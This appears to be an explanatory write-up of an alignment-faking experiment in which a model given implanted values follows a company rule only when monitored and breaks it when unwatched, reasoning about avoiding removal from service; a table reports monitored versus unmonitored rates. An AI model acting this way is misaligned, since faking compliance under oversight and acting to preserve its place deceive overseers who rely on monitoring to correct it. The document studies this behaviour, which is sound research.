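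They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well and following a company rule that made it less helpful to users. As a sales agent, it had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. In the other two tasks, it had to skip error checks for users who didn't pay, or send questions on sensitive subjects to a weaker model. According to the company's instructions, breaking the rule could lead to the model's removal from service.

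Every rewarded episode was monitored, so a model that always followed the rule would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when watched. The researchers measured the difference in how often the model followed the rule when monitored and when unmonitored. They measured this before reinforcement learning and compared the model with one that had learned about monitoring but had not received the special values.

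| Task | Model with special values: monitored / unmonitored | Comparison model: monitored / unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% / 0.0% | 47.3% / 12.1% |
| Sensitive questions | 19.4% / 1.4% | 95.8% / 95.8% |
| Error checks | 1.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the average difference for the model with special values rose from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95, depending on the task. When the model followed the rule under monitoring, its written reasoning nearly always described this as a way to avoid some consequence of being caught. In one example from before this training, the reasoning included the concern that future customers would get no help if the model lost its place as a sales agent.

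This model didn't seem to want approval for its own sake. It gave its overseers what they rewarded so that it could go on helping people. When nobody was watching, it recommended the cheaper plan. Immediate approval would not have corrected it, because each monitored action followed the rule. A model with a harmful goal could protect that goal in the same way.

The experiment shows that ordinary rewards can strengthen such behaviour, but not how often it would arise by itself. The researchers had implanted the values and worded the requests so that as much of the model's rule-following as possible came from reasoning about how to stay in service. After the same reinforcement learning, the comparison model's behaviour did not depend on monitoring in two of the three tasks, and depended on it only somewhat in the third. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the whole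 training sequence rather than to reinforcement learning alone.

The sales results also show that the difference in behaviour reveals little about motive. Before reinforcement learning, the difference was 35 points for the comparison model and only 10 for the model with special values. The researchers concluded that the comparison model was mostly following company policy because another language model classified its written reasoning that way. If that classification was wrong, or the written reasoning left out what caused the choice, the conclusion about motives would be wrong too, though the measurements of behaviour would still be valid.

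The behaviour carried over from each training task to the others, but not to a separate test of whether models scheme to preserve themselves. The researchers fully reproduced the result with one Qwen model and partly with another, but not with the Nemotron models they tried. They also cite a 2026 study of unmodified leading models that found such scheming was rare and easily disrupted unless the prompts encouraged it.
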